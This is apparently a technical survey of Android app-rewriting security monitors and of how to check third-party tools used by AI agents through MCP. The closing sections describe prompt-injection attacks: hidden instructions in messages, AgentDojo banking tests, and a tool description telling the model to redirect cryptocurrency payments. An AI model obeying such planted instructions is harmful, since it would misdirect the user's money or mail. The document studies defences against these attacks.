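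Xu and colleagues rejected silently refusing to load native libraries, because legitimate apps that need them would crash. They also decided against trying to recognise malicious libraries, because malware authors would disguise their code to avoid detection, as they already do with antivirus software.

The preferred design for Aurasium was to restrict native code so that it could not write to protected memory, make system calls directly or jump to arbitrary points in the C library. There was no time to build this, so Aurasium instead asks the user whether to allow the library, and explains that allowing it may make Aurasium ineffective from then on.

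Backes and colleagues reached the same compromise. AppGuard could block native libraries by intercepting `System.loadLibrary()`, but they considered this impractical and had AppGuard warn the user instead. They report that when I-ARM-Droid finds native calls in an app, it stops rewriting the app and notifies the user. Stopping avoids giving the user a false sense of protection, but the user must either run the original app or go without it.

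AppGuard catches calls from native code to watched Java methods, but it cannot monitor system calls from native code, even in a benign app. Backes and colleagues wrote that Aurasium can detect sensitive operations in native code, provided that the code uses the C library and not its own replacement.

### How common native code was

The early papers treated native code as rare. Backes and colleagues relied on an estimate of 5% from *Hey, You, Get Off of My Market* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2012), which searched 204,040 apps from five marketplaces for malware. Xu and colleagues found native libraries in 226 (7.5%) of 3,031 apps from a single third-party store.

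In their own count, Backes and colleagues found native libraries in 3,905 of 25,482 apps (15%). The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Store | Games | Other apps | All apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 1,110 of 2,838 (39%) | 1,102 of 6,670 (17%) | 2,212 of 9,508 (23%) |
| SlideMe | 1,244 of 5,920 (21%) | 449 of 10,054 (4.5%) | 1,693 of 15,974 (11%) |

They suggested that their figure was higher than 5% because their sample contained many games, which often use game engines written in native code. This explains only part of the difference, since 9.3% of the non-game apps also had native libraries. Games also don't explain the gap between the stores, since SlideMe had a larger share of games than Google Play (37% against 30%) but less native code.

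Backes and colleagues concluded that AppGuard was a safe solution for over 90% of apps other than games. The same reasoning gives 77% for all the Google Play apps in their sample, including games.

In *Going Native*, Afonso and colleagues looked for five signs of native code in 1,208,476 free apps downloaded from Google Play between May 2012 and August 2014. They found at least one sign in 446,562 apps (37.0%). This apparent sharp rise may be overstated, because the most common sign was a call that starts another program, which may be one that comes with Android. In later tests, 27,701 apps started a program, but only 148 started one of their own.

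Only 221,515 of the apps (18.3%) contained a native binary, a smaller share than AppGuard's 23% for Google Play. The two samples therefore show no increase in this period, although the researchers may have selected their apps differently.

Afonso and colleagues also ran each of the 446,562 apps for two minutes with automated input. Native code ran in 149,949 of them, or 12.4% of all the apps examined. They studied 20 of the remaining apps by hand and found that in at least eight, the native code was in a part of a third-party library that the app never used.

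A later thesis by Graux (2020), *Challenges of Native Android Applications*, says that more than a third of available apps contain native code. This figure appears to be the 37.0% from *Going Native*, which Graux cites, rather than a new count.

The best evidence of a rise comes from *JuCify* (2021), which applies the same measure to apps from several years. The apps come from AndroZoo, a research archive that collects them from several stores. The study counts an app as benign if no antivirus program flagged it, and as malicious if at least ten did.

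| Year | Benign apps with a native library | Malicious apps with a native library |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 34.9% | 72.8% |
| 2016 | 36.7% | 73.6% |
| 2017 | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| 2018 | 62.8% | 77.3% |
| 2019 | 63.3% | 92.0% |
| 2020 | 57.1% | 69.9% |

Part of the rise among benign apps may reflect changes in which apps AndroZoo collected, and the malicious figure for 2020 is based on only 638 apps. Even so, the share of benign apps with native libraries rose so much that the early assumption of 5% is no longer useful.

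Frameworks probably account for some of the increase. *JuCify* identified calls from bytecode to native code in a smaller sample of benign apps, and 82.7% of those calls went to one function of Mono, which runs .NET programs on Android. A developer who uses such a framework includes native code without having to write any.

More recent work gives different percentages because it samples different apps. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2024) found native libraries in about 38% of 100,000 AndroZoo apps, but these date from 2011 to 2021, and the older ones lower the figure. The share is higher among popular apps. *Too Quiet in the Library* (2019) found at least one native library in 145 of the top 200 apps on Google Play (72.5%).

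### Can a user answer the warning?

On a phone with 50 apps, about four would contain native code at the rate in Aurasium's sample, and about 29 at the 2020 rate for benign apps. Most users would probably learn to tap "allow", especially since refusing may crash the app they have just installed.

The warning also gives users little to base a decision on. When FakePlayer tried to send a premium text message, Aurasium could show the number and the message. When an app loads a native library, Aurasium cannot determine what the library will do, so the user has to judge the developer's intentions.

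The figures from *JuCify* allow a rough estimate of how much the warning reveals. Over all six years, 73% of malicious apps and 44% of benign apps contained a native library. Suppose that one in every 100 apps a user installs is malicious. This is a high rate for ordinary stores, since Zhou and colleagues identified only 211 malicious apps among their 204,040. The probability that an app with a native library is malicious is then:

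```
(0.01 × 0.731) / (0.01 × 0.731 + 0.99 × 0.438) = 0.017
```

The warning raises the probability that an app is malicious from 1% to 1.7%. A user who rejected every app with a warning would reject about 59 harmless apps for every malicious one, and 27% of malicious apps would cause no warning. With the 2018 percentages alone, the probability would rise only to 1.2%.

These numbers are approximate. An app may contain a library but never load it, so no warning appears. Graux also found no clear threshold of antivirus detections that separates malicious apps from harmless ones. But slightly different percentages would give a similar result, because native code is common in both groups.

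Neither the Aurasium nor the AppGuard paper reports a test of how people responded to the warning. Backes and colleagues had argued that users usually lack the information to judge whether an app needs a permission. A question about native code is harder to answer because it concerns a programming technique rather than something familiar, such as the contact list. Graux describes a fake Pokémon Go app that carried malware and spread in countries where the real game was not yet available. Impatient players were willing to grant it any permission, and a warning about a native library would probably not have stopped them.

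### Restricting native code

Other researchers built the kind of restrictions that Xu and colleagues had planned. NaClDroid keeps native libraries in the app's process but confines them to a sandbox that limits which memory they can read and write. NativeGuard, an earlier system, moves them to a separate process and gives that process no permissions.

Afonso and colleagues tested whether ordinary apps could work under such a rule. In two-minute runs, 3,669 apps used a permission from native code, most often to reach the network or shared storage, so NativeGuard's rule would have broken at least these apps.

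They therefore proposed deriving the rules from the recorded behaviour of real apps. One set of rules allowed everything that 99% of the apps that ran native code had done. It blocked 10 of 13 known root exploits, attacks that use a system bug to gain full control of the phone. It would also have interfered with at least 1,483 apps.

Speed would seldom be a problem. NativeGuard slowed a test program by 27% when Java and native code exchanged about 4,000 calls a second, but the apps in *Going Native* averaged 1.4 a second. Adoption is the greater problem. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* describes these sandboxes as unrealistic for everyday use because people rarely install them.

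### Greedy apps and hostile apps

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the app's author is trying to do. A greedy app collects more data than it needs but is not built to evade a monitor. Backes and colleagues cite an older version of Twitter's official app, which uploaded phone numbers and email addresses from users' contact lists without telling them. The app read the contacts through Android's normal interface, so AppGuard could block the request. Users lost only the automatic friend suggestions and could still add friends by hand.

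Inlined monitors suit this use. Native code could still cause accidental gaps, since a benign game might open network connections from a native library that AppGuard does not monitor. *Going Native* suggests that this was uncommon. Of the 149,949 apps that ran native code, 1,818 (1.2%) used the network permission from it, although the tests were short, so this is a minimum. A user limiting a particular app with AppGuard can reduce the remaining risk by recording the phone's network traffic and looking for connections that the monitor did not report.

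The published tests are weak evidence about hostile apps, whose developers may try to defeat the monitor. Xu and colleagues showed that Aurasium could intercept the actions of real malware, including NickySpy, which sent the phone's identity number by text message, but its developers had not written it with Aurasium in mind. Backes and colleagues reported finding no app that tried to circumvent AppGuard, but a successful attempt could easily go unnoticed.

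As with Boxify, a hostile app can detect Aurasium and refuse to run. Xu and colleagues could have hidden some of Aurasium's traces, but they expected a determined opponent to find others.

An inlined monitor should therefore not be the only protection against an app that may be hostile. Removing the app's platform permission, as Dr. Android does, still works against native code unless the app exploits a bug in Android itself. The same caution applies to an AI agent's tool with its own file and network access, because checking the agent's calls does not control what the tool does afterwards.

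## Distributing rewritten apps and keeping them current

A rewriter processes one version of an app, so when the app's developer fixes a security flaw and publishes an update, somebody has to rewrite the app again. The inserted monitor also has to keep working on each new release of Android, which neither the app's developer nor the rewriter's developer controls.

### Why updates stop

Suppose a phone has version 1.0 of the weather app, signed with the rewriter's key. When the store offers version 1.1, signed with the developer's key, Android rejects the update because the certificates differ. The user stays on version 1.0 and keeps any flaws that version 1.1 fixed.

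People install a rewriting tool for protection, but it also stops them from receiving security fixes. Backes and colleagues acknowledged that this could make the phone less secure.

Xu and colleagues defend re-signing by saying that people would mostly use Aurasium on standalone apps from untrusted sources. This defence also partly applies to the loss of automatic updates, because a game from an unknown website may never have had them. It is weaker for a browser or messaging app from Google Play, which handles content from strangers and whose developer may fix flaws every few weeks.

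### AppGuard as a substitute for the store

Backes and colleagues had AppGuard take over the Play Store's job of looking for new versions. They wrote in 2013 that no comparable system could rewrite and update apps directly on the phone. To put an app under AppGuard's control, the user went through these steps:

1. The user turned on "Unknown sources", the Android setting that allowed apps from outside the Play Store.
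2. The user chose an installed app. Android kept the packages of installed apps where any app could read them, so AppGuard could copy the APK, add its loader and sign the result.
3. Android asked the user to confirm the removal of the original app.
4. Android asked the user to confirm the installation of the rewritten one.

AppGuard had to ask the user to confirm both the removal of the original app and the installation of the rewritten one, because Android does not let an ordinary app install or remove others by itself. When AppGuard later found a new version of an app, it prompted the user to download the update, then rewrote it and replaced the old copy.

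Switching from an original app to its AppGuard-rewritten version erased the app's data, but later updates preserved it. The first switch required removing the original app and installing the rewritten one. AppGuard then signed each new version with the same replacement key as the last, so Android accepted it as an update. Of the Saarland group's publications, von Styp-Rekowsky's describes the first switch when it says that reinstalling a rewritten app means losing data, while the 2013 report describes the later updates, "such that no app data is lost".

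| Change on the phone | Do the certificates match? | The app's private data |
|---|---|---|
| Original app to rewritten app | No | Lost |
| Rewritten app to the store's new version | No | Lost, if the user removes the rewritten app to make room |
| Rewritten app to a newer rewritten version | Yes | Kept |
| Rewritten app back to the original | No | Lost |

The last row matters to anyone who tries AppGuard on a single app and then changes their mind. Data also stored on a server, such as a mailbox, would come back after the next login, but saved games or local notes might not. AppGuard did not work on preinstalled apps because users could not uninstall them.

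Backes and colleagues timed the rewriting of 15 apps on a Galaxy Nexus. The times ranged from 2.6 seconds for a barcode scanner to 44.3 seconds for Instagram, and their figures average 17 seconds. At that rate, if a user had 50 rewritten apps and each was updated once a month, rewriting them would take about 14 minutes a month. The user would probably find the 50 prompts more annoying than the wait.

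Rewriting could also break an app each time it was updated. In AppGuard's large test, 0.7% of working apps crashed after rewriting. If every new version carried that risk independently, 50 apps with monthly updates would produce about four broken updates a year. The real number is probably lower, because an app that works after one rewrite will usually work after the next, but testing one version does not guarantee this.

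Rewriting also made Backes SRT, the company behind AppGuard, partly responsible for keeping apps current. Developers still wrote the updates, but the company had to supply software that detected each one and rewrote it correctly. If the company stopped doing this, its users' rewritten apps would no longer receive updates.

Backes SRT released the free version of AppGuard in July 2012, but it could not update the apps it monitored. According to Saarland University's *Saarbrücken computer scientists’ anti-spyware app crosses one million downloads* (2013), update support came with the paid version, AppGuard Pro, which went on sale in April 2013. Anyone who rewrote an app in the first month and left it alone would have gone about nine months without its security fixes.

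### Policies as temporary repairs

AppGuard could also protect against some Android security flaws before an official fix reached users. Phone makers often took months to pass on Google's fixes, so Backes and colleagues wrote policies to protect phones in the meantime.

At that time, any Android app could read the user's photos without a permission. A demonstration app, disguised as a timer, uploaded them to a public photo site. AppGuard's MediaStorePolicy stopped this app by blocking queries to the database that holds the photos. Until version 2.3.4, Android's browser also let other apps run JavaScript inside the page the user had open. AppGuard could not rewrite the browser, so another policy stopped monitored apps from sending it requests to do this.

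Both repairs protected the phone only from apps that the user had rewritten. One unmonitored app could still copy all the photos. Somebody also had to write a policy for each new flaw, so the repairs were a stopgap until the official fix arrived and a poor substitute for the app developers' own fixes.

### From Dalvik to ART

AppGuard's 2013 version worked by changing pointers in Dalvik's internal method records. Backes and colleagues expected to adapt it easily if Google changed the layout of those records, but Google replaced Dalvik entirely in Android 5.0.

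Dalvik interpreted an app's bytecode and compiled only the most frequently run parts while the app ran. From Android 5.0, a compiler on the phone, dex2oat, translated the bytecode into machine code when the user installed the app. ART normally ran this machine code instead of the bytecode, so AppGuard's method of replacing one pointer to bytecode with another was no longer suitable.

The group would have had to redevelop the redirection for ART, which is much more work than adjusting a few offsets. This was possible, since Boxify used a similar technique inside its own main process on Android 5.0 and 5.1.

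The first version of AppGuard, from 2012, rewrote the app's own calls and was less vulnerable to the change. The improvement that let the 2013 version catch more calls, and change policies without rewriting the app, also made it depend on a part of Android that lasted less than two more years. Von Styp-Rekowsky later wrote that AppGuard "relied only on public APIs", which fits the 2012 version but not the 2013 one.

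*ARTist* (Backes, Bugiel and colleagues, 2017) listed other well-known research systems that depended on a modified Dalvik and could not run on Android 5.0 or later. One was TaintDroid, which tracked private data as it moved through an app.

Android's internal interfaces also changed in smaller ways. Von Styp-Rekowsky compared the interfaces of 25 system services across releases from 4.1 to 5.0, counting methods and parameters that Google had added, removed or altered. The number of changes was moderate overall and largest when a new major version came out. A tool that unpacks Binder requests, as Aurasium does, has to be updated for every change that affects the services it monitors.

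### Limits on hidden interfaces

Android's library contains many methods and fields that Google uses internally and does not offer to app developers, but apps could still access them by reflection. Since Android 9, ART checks these attempts and can throw an error, which crashes an app that does not handle it.

Ling, Liu and colleagues, in *Prison Break of Android Reflection Restriction and Defense*, describe how Android sorts the hidden methods and fields:

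| List | Can an ordinary app use it by reflection? |
|---|---|
| Whitelist | Yes |
| Graylist | Only if the app's target level is no higher than the limit for that method or field |
| Blacklist | No |

The target level is the number developers use to declare which Android version they built an app for. It also affects which methods a monitor inside the app can use, because Android treats the monitor's code as the app's own. Suppose the monitor uses a graylisted method with a limit of 28, the level of Android 9. This works while the weather app targets level 28. If the developer then publishes a routine update that targets level 29, for Android 10, the monitor loses access to the method, even though neither the phone nor the monitor has changed.

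A monitor can still intercept public methods such as openConnection() under this rule. The rule affects tools that use non-public parts of Android, such as Boxify, which used reflection to replace an app's link to Android's directory of services. Researchers have found ways around the checks because they run inside the app's own process, but a privacy tool that depended on such a workaround would break as soon as Google closed it.

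### ARTist: changing the app while the phone compiles it

ARTist was the Saarland group's attempt to make use of ART. It leaves the APK alone and changes the machine code that the phone makes from it:

1. The user picks an installed app in ARTist's own app, which carries a modified copy of dex2oat.
2. ARTist combines a copy of the app's bytecode with a small library that decides what the policy allows.
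3. The modified compiler turns each method into a graph, with nodes that roughly correspond to bytecode instructions.
4. An added compiler pass searches the graph for calls that need a permission and inserts a call to the policy library before each one.
5. The compiler optimises the result and produces machine code, which ARTist puts in place of the phone's existing compiled file.

The developer's signature remains valid because it covers the APK, which has not changed. The store's updates therefore install normally, and the user keeps the app's data.

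An app update removes the monitor because the phone compiles the new version with its ordinary compiler, which adds no checks. An Android update can do the same to every app at once. Backes and colleagues planned to have ARTist listen for Android's notice that an app had changed and process the app again before the user opened it. They conceded that the user might open the app first, but they thought ARTist could finish in time.

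If AppGuard's update service stopped, the user kept an old app with its monitor, whereas if ARTist reacts too slowly, the user has a current app without one. For a well-meaning app that collects too much data, a missing monitor seems less harmful than an outdated version, since a missing security fix can expose the user to attackers. For an app that the user distrusts, a missing monitor is worse, because the app may need only a moment to upload the contact list.

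ARTist's prototype also needed privileges that ordinary apps don't have, because Android protects the folder where it keeps compiled code. It therefore lost the main advantage of rewriting, which is that it works on an unmodified phone. The ARTist paper suggests running the app inside a sandbox such as Boxify, which could substitute the changed file when the app starts.

To test ARTist, the group collected 3,060 popular apps and discarded those that they could not download or that crashed before any change. ARTist processed 1,761 of the remaining 1,911 (92%), and these ran without crashing on the same random input that the unmodified apps had been tested with. The success rate was lower in some categories, such as finance (30 of 37) and social (25 of 33). Some failures seemed unrelated to ARTist, such as a permission error that should already have appeared in the unmodified app. The true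 rate is therefore probably higher than 92%, but the test doesn't show by how much.

A compiler also keeps changing. An early study of ART had documented version 45 of the format for compiled apps, and by February 2017 Google had reached version 79. The ARTist group had added only a small amount of code to dex2oat, which made new versions easier to keep up with, though someone still had to do that work.

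### What Android itself took over

Android 6.0 removed much of the need for AppGuard by making apps ask for sensitive permissions while they run and letting users refuse or later withdraw each one. At first this applied fully only to apps built for the new system, a limitation that von Styp-Rekowsky criticised. From 2018, Google Play required new apps and updates to target recent Android versions, so developers who used the store could no longer avoid the prompts.

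AppGuard's policies are a useful list for checking how far Android has come. Backes and colleagues tested nine, one of which protected the monitor itself. The other eight compare with Android in 2026 as follows:

| AppGuard policy | What Android offers in 2026 | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Nothing at the permission prompt, because Android grants INTERNET at installation | A list of permitted servers for each app |
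| Camera | A prompt, with the option to allow access once | A false "no camera" answer |
| Microphone | A prompt, with the option to allow access once | A harmless substitute recording |
| Contacts | A prompt for the contact list | A limit on the fields that an app with this permission can read |
| Calendar | A prompt for the calendar | A choice of particular calendars |
| Costs | Prompts for calls and texts, and a warning before premium texts | A cap on the number of calls or texts |
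| Photos | A choice of individual photos, since Android 14 | Little that AppGuard offered |
| Encrypted connections | Encryption by default for apps built for Android 9 or later | A way for the user to overrule a developer who opts out |

Android has also adopted two of Mr. Hide's ideas in some form. Since Android 12, users can limit an app to their approximate location, and since Android 10, ordinary apps cannot read the phone's IMEI.

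The largest gap, which Jeon and colleagues measured in 2011, is that an app needing one server still receives permission to contact all of them. Android also has no general rule that depends on an app's earlier actions. AppGuard could block an app's Internet access after the app had read the contacts, or limit how many stamps a user could buy by premium text message in the German postal service's app.

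It is harder to convince users that they need a tool to fill these gaps. Refusing an app access to the camera or the contact list is easy to understand, and Android now allows it without any rewriting. A separate tool is left with the more technical controls, which require users to know which servers an app should contact.

### A million downloads and a lost store listing

AppGuard was the only one of these systems to become a large-scale consumer product, and its history shows how hard it is to distribute a rewriting tool. A July 2012 press release on idw, a German science news service, announced that the free version was available on Google Play. By February 2013, *Computer scientists prevent data theft on smartphones and tablet computers* (2013) was directing readers to the German software site heise.de. AppGuard Pro appeared on Google Play that April for €3.99, and Samsung had invited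 the company to offer it in Samsung's own store.

Saarland University announced on April 30, 2013 that AppGuard had passed one million downloads. The total combined 178,272 downloads counted by the software site chip.de with those from the company's own website, which must therefore have supplied more than 820,000. The number of people who used AppGuard was probably much smaller, since someone who fetched a new version by hand may have been counted twice, and others will have tried the app once and removed it. Still, the figure shows that many people wanted control over permissions and were willing to look for it outside Google's store.

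In 2013, Stephan Huber and Siegfried Rasthofer, two security researchers in Darmstadt, reported a flaw in AppGuard Pro that let other apps change its settings. AppGuard Pro had disappeared from Google Play a few days before they found the flaw, according to Paderborn University's *Responsible Disclosure*. The company confirmed the problem the day they reported it and released a fix some weeks later. Because the app was no longer on Google Play, which the researchers called its most important update channel, they had to advise users to download the new version manually.

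The store could not deliver the existing fix for AppGuard's security flaw, just as it could not deliver fixes to the apps AppGuard had rewritten. The flaw was more serious than one in a weather app because it was in the monitor's settings and affected every app that relied on them.

Huber and Rasthofer gave no reason for the removal, but Google's treatment of other privacy tools suggests one. Google's agreement with developers forbade apps that "interfere with other applications". CIO's *Google yanks new ad-blocking app from the Play Store* describes this rule in connection with Adblock Fast, which blocked advertisements in Samsung's browser through an interface Samsung had provided for the purpose. A similar app stayed in the store. Google also removed Disconnect Mobile, a privacy app, and ITPro's *Google under fire for banning privacy app from Play Store* quotes its developers' complaint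 that the agreement was broad enough to ban almost anything.

If the rule covered a browser extension that used an official interface, it presumably also covered an app that replaced other developers' apps with altered copies, though this does not prove that Google applied it to AppGuard Pro. A company selling such a tool still depended on a store whose terms gave the owner a reason to remove it.

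### Copyright and abandoned code

Von Styp-Rekowsky conceded that rewriting was in a "legal gray area", because it meant changing other people's programs and signing the result. He listed avoiding these legal concerns as one of Boxify's advantages.

The second version of AppGuard left the monitored app's existing instructions as they were, but it still added a loader to the bytecode and signed the package with a new key. Saarland University understated these changes in its publicity when it said that AppGuard no longer accessed the app's code.

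Where the rewriting took place may also matter. AppGuard altered the user's existing copy on the user's own phone. A website that accepts an app and sends back a changed version makes and distributes altered copies itself, which gives the app's developer a clearer target for a complaint. None of the research groups reported a court case that settles how much this difference matters.

The research code was written for old versions of Android. Backes and colleagues evaluated the second AppGuard on Android 4.1.2. Boxify's prototype supported versions up to 5.1, and the part of ARTist that enforced permissions supported only Android 6, because it relied on a list of protected methods for a particular release. The code for Aurasium and ARTist is public, so others can still study it, but anyone who wanted to use it on a phone sold in 2026 would have to update it for about ten major Android versions.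 In Samhi's test, ACVTool handled fewer than half of newer apps after four years without maintenance, which suggests that such tools become outdated quickly.

### Companies that wrap their own apps

App rewriting has lasted longer inside companies, where it is called app wrapping. An employer may want a work app to require a PIN or to stop staff from copying customer data into personal apps. Microsoft's Intune App Wrapping Tool adds such controls to a finished Android app without its source code. Citrix offered a similar tool called MDX.

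Microsoft's tool uses a technique close to that of the research systems, but companies can more easily sign the rewritten app with its original key. In 2025, Microsoft's conditions limited the tool to apps that a company had developed itself or commissioned, and excluded apps from Google Play and apps that were already wrapped. The company therefore usually controlled the original signing key or could ask the developer who did. Microsoft advised signing the wrapped app with the same certificate as before, which avoids the refused updates and lost data that AppGuard's users faced.

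Wrapping changes one APK, so the administrator still has to wrap, sign, test and distribute every new release of the app. The administrator also has to wrap the app again for each new version of the wrapping tool, which may be necessary after a change in Android, even if the app's developer has changed nothing. A company can plan this work for a handful of internal apps, but AppGuard's users needed it for every app on their phones, whenever its developer published an update.

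Both vendors came to prefer software development kits, libraries that developers build into the app themselves, for more demanding apps. Microsoft recommends wrapping for simple internal apps and its development kit for complex apps and those in public stores. Citrix retired MDX wrapping and moved customers to its own kit. With a kit, the developer tests the controls together with the rest of the app and signs both with the original key, so each update already includes the monitor. However, the developer has to agree to this, and the researchers had turned to rewriting because they could not count on that agreement.

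## Choosing where to check a third-party agent tool

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act by calling tools, such as functions that search the web, read files or send email. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents by sending them a list with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The agent uses a tool by sending back its name and arguments, such as "search" and "otters" in an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's programming libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

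Many of these servers come from people the agent's developer doesn't know. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not its current task needs it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP and found that only 37.2% wait for approval before running a tool.

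The simplest tool wrapper is a call filter, which compares each call with a list of rules. In *Progent* (2025), for example, each rule names a tool and allows or forbids calls to it depending on their arguments. The Android monitors Aurasium and AppGuard checked what an untrusted app requested from the phone, whereas a call filter checks what the agent requests from an untrusted tool. When the tool then opens files or network connections, those requests do not pass through the filter.

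### Three places where a tool can run

A tool may be a library function that runs in the agent's process. A wrapper can take the function's place, check the arguments, call the original and change the result, much as I-ARM-Droid's stubs did. It can also replace the functions the library uses to open files and connections, which is closer to AppGuard. But a hostile app that defeated AppGuard regained only its own permissions, whereas a library function shares memory, including any passwords stored there, with the agent and often with other tools. In Python, a common language for agents, the tool can also put the original function back in place of the wrapper while the program runs. An advertising library is a better Android comparison because it had all the permissions of the app around it.

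A tool may also be a local server, a separate program that the agent application starts on the same computer. The two usually exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, and a wrapper between them can check or change every call and result. If the wrapper runs in its own process, the server cannot simply overwrite it. But a desktop operating system normally gives the server all the rights of the user who started it, so the server can read that user's files without receiving a call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises applications to warn users about this and to start local servers in a sandbox with minimal rights.

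A local server in a sandbox resembles an app in Boxify, except that Android supplied the isolated process for Boxify, while on a desktop somebody has to set one up. Android also enforced its permissions centrally. By contrast, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that each MCP server has to implement its own authorization, and that some perform no checks at all.

Finally, a tool may run on someone else's computers, where the agent's developer cannot rewrite or sandbox it. A wrapper can check the arguments before they leave and the result when it comes back, but it cannot control what happens in between. Similarly, the Android monitors could not control what a server did once they had approved it.

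A wrapper also restricts only the callers who go through it, so it does not protect a hosted service that accepts direct calls from anyone. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live hosted servers, of which 40.55% offered tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools, on a group of 640 internet-facing servers, whose names and descriptions suggest that they let callers run operating system commands without credentials. If such a server stores a company's mail password, a filter on the company's own agent will not stop a stranger from calling the server directly.

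### What the Android systems predict

The Android work suggests three things about tool wrappers:

- A wrapper in the tool's own process limits only honest tools. A hostile one can alter the wrapper or go around it, as native code could with Aurasium and AppGuard.
- A broker fails safe if it alone holds a credential. The broker is a separate program that carries out approved operations for the tool, as Mr. Hide did for apps. A tool that avoids the broker cannot perform any operation that needs the credential.
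- The operating system has to close the tool's own access to files and the network, since using them requires neither the credential nor the broker.

For a local tool, the broker also depends on the operating system. If the broker keeps a mail password in a file and the tool runs under the same user account, the tool can read the password directly. Mr. Hide did not have this problem because Android separates the files of different apps by default. On a desktop, the broker and the tool need separate user accounts or containers (restricted environments with their own view of files and the network).

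### An email tool limited to one domain

Suppose a company lets its agent send email through a third-party tool, but only to addresses at example.org. The mail service's own permission may be too broad for this. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, observe that a permission to send mail does not specify which mail, just as Android's INTERNET permission did not specify which server. The company could add a call filter with this rule, in simplified notation:

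```
allow send_email
    if every address in to, cc and bcc is at example.org
otherwise refuse
```

This rule protects against the agent's mistakes and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. If the hidden text causes the model to write to an outside address, the filter blocks the call.

The rule does not limit what the tool does, because the tool holds the mail password and sends the message itself. The tool can accept a permitted call to email anna@example.org and then send a hidden copy to another address. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which the email package postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before one that leaked mail.

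With a broker, the company takes the password away from the tool. The broker has to sit between the tool and the mail service:

1. The agent calls the tool with the recipients, subject and text.
2. The tool prepares the message and passes it to the broker.
3. The broker checks the full list of delivery addresses, including hidden copies.
4. If every address is at example.org, the broker logs in to the mail service and sends the message it has just checked. Otherwise, it returns an error.

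The broker must check the recipient list that the mail service will use for delivery. The "To" line that the reader sees is part of the message text and can differ from that list. The broker should also allow only sending, because the password used for sending may also let its holder read the mailbox or set up automatic forwarding.

| Event | Call filter between agent and tool | Broker between tool and mail service |
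|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to write to an outside address | Refused | Refused |
| The tool adds a hidden copy to an outside address | Sent | Refused |
| The tool contacts the mail service directly | Works, because the tool has the password | Fails, because the tool has no password |
| The tool uploads the text to its developer's server | Works | Works, unless the operating system blocks the connection |
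| The agent sends a secret to a permitted address | Sent, unless a rule checks the text | Sent, unless a rule checks the text |

If the tool runs locally, the company can prevent the upload in the fourth row by running the tool in a container that can connect only to the broker. If the tool is a hosted service, its operator receives the text whatever the company does. The company can still protect its mail account by entering the broker's address as the mail server, if the service allows that. Otherwise, the company has to give the service a credential for the account and trust the operator.

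### What tests of call checks found

A call filter works only if the agent cannot perform the same action another way. Kodathala built an authorization gateway on a separate machine and tested it with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for commands, files and web access. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway lacked complete mediation. Kodathala proposes disabling the overlapping tools, allowing the agent network access only through the gateway, and keeping all credentials on the gateway.

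When calls did go through the gateway, it enforced its rules reliably. Kodathala gave two models tasks from the banking section of AgentDojo, a test that places malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients and blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. But neither model had completed an attack even without the gateway, so the only measurable change was a drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 100% to 80%. This happened because the gateway refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

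*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of arranging the same checks. One used a central program that manages all calls, and the other divided the work between a gateway and the service behind it. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks, which suggests that the arrangement matters less than whether every call receives the same checks.

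Liu's result assumes that the tool code isn't malicious. Each tool connects to the central program through an adapter that runs in the same process, and Liu states that a malicious adapter could call internal functions or change shared data. Liu excludes such adapters from the security claims, and Backes and colleagues accepted the same limit for AppGuard. Neither Liu nor Kodathala tested a hostile tool inside the wrapper's process, so the case against in-process wrappers still rests on how shared memory works and on experience with Android. Liu also found that checks on individual calls miss sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination, as in the last row of the email table.

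### Closing the tool's own access

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared what a user approves with what a local server can do in *My Credentials, Please*. When an application requests approval for a call, it shows the arguments, but the server behind the call usually keeps access to all of the user's files. Of the 4,806 servers they classified, 787 (16.4%) could access files although their main purpose was something else. This is a rough first screening, because many of these servers have a good reason to store some data.

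The group then ran selected tools and confirmed 150 cases in which certain arguments made a tool return a file from outside its proper area. When they repeated each call in an operating system sandbox, it no longer returned the file's contents, and an ordinary call still worked. These cases show that operating system limits can stop this kind of access without breaking the tool, but they don't measure how often, because the researchers counted a case as confirmed only if the sandbox contained it.

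*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a permission system for MCP servers that is modelled on Android's. Each server gets a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the agent starts the server, the user replaces these with specific permissions, such as access to one folder or one web address.

AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a Docker container. Only the approved folders exist inside the container, and a firewall blocks connections to other addresses. The researchers first tried a server that steals an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers:

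| How the server ran | Result |
|---|---|
| Without AgentBound | It read the key and sent it out |
| With the network blocked | It read the key but could not send it |
| With files and network restricted | It could not read the key |

The researchers also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. Going by their descriptions, AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight of them and some of the attacks in a ninth. One was a maps server whose code replaced Google's address with another, which the firewall blocked. AgentBound did not stop a clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The clock server stayed within its permissions, and the payment tool was allowed to make payments. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand during the test, so they may have chosen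 tighter limits than an ordinary user would.

AgentBound added 0.6 ms to an average operation on a Mac and 0.29 ms on Linux. Based on the published times, starting a server took 89 to 433 ms longer. Few users would notice the delay because an agent usually starts a server once and then spends seconds waiting for its language model.

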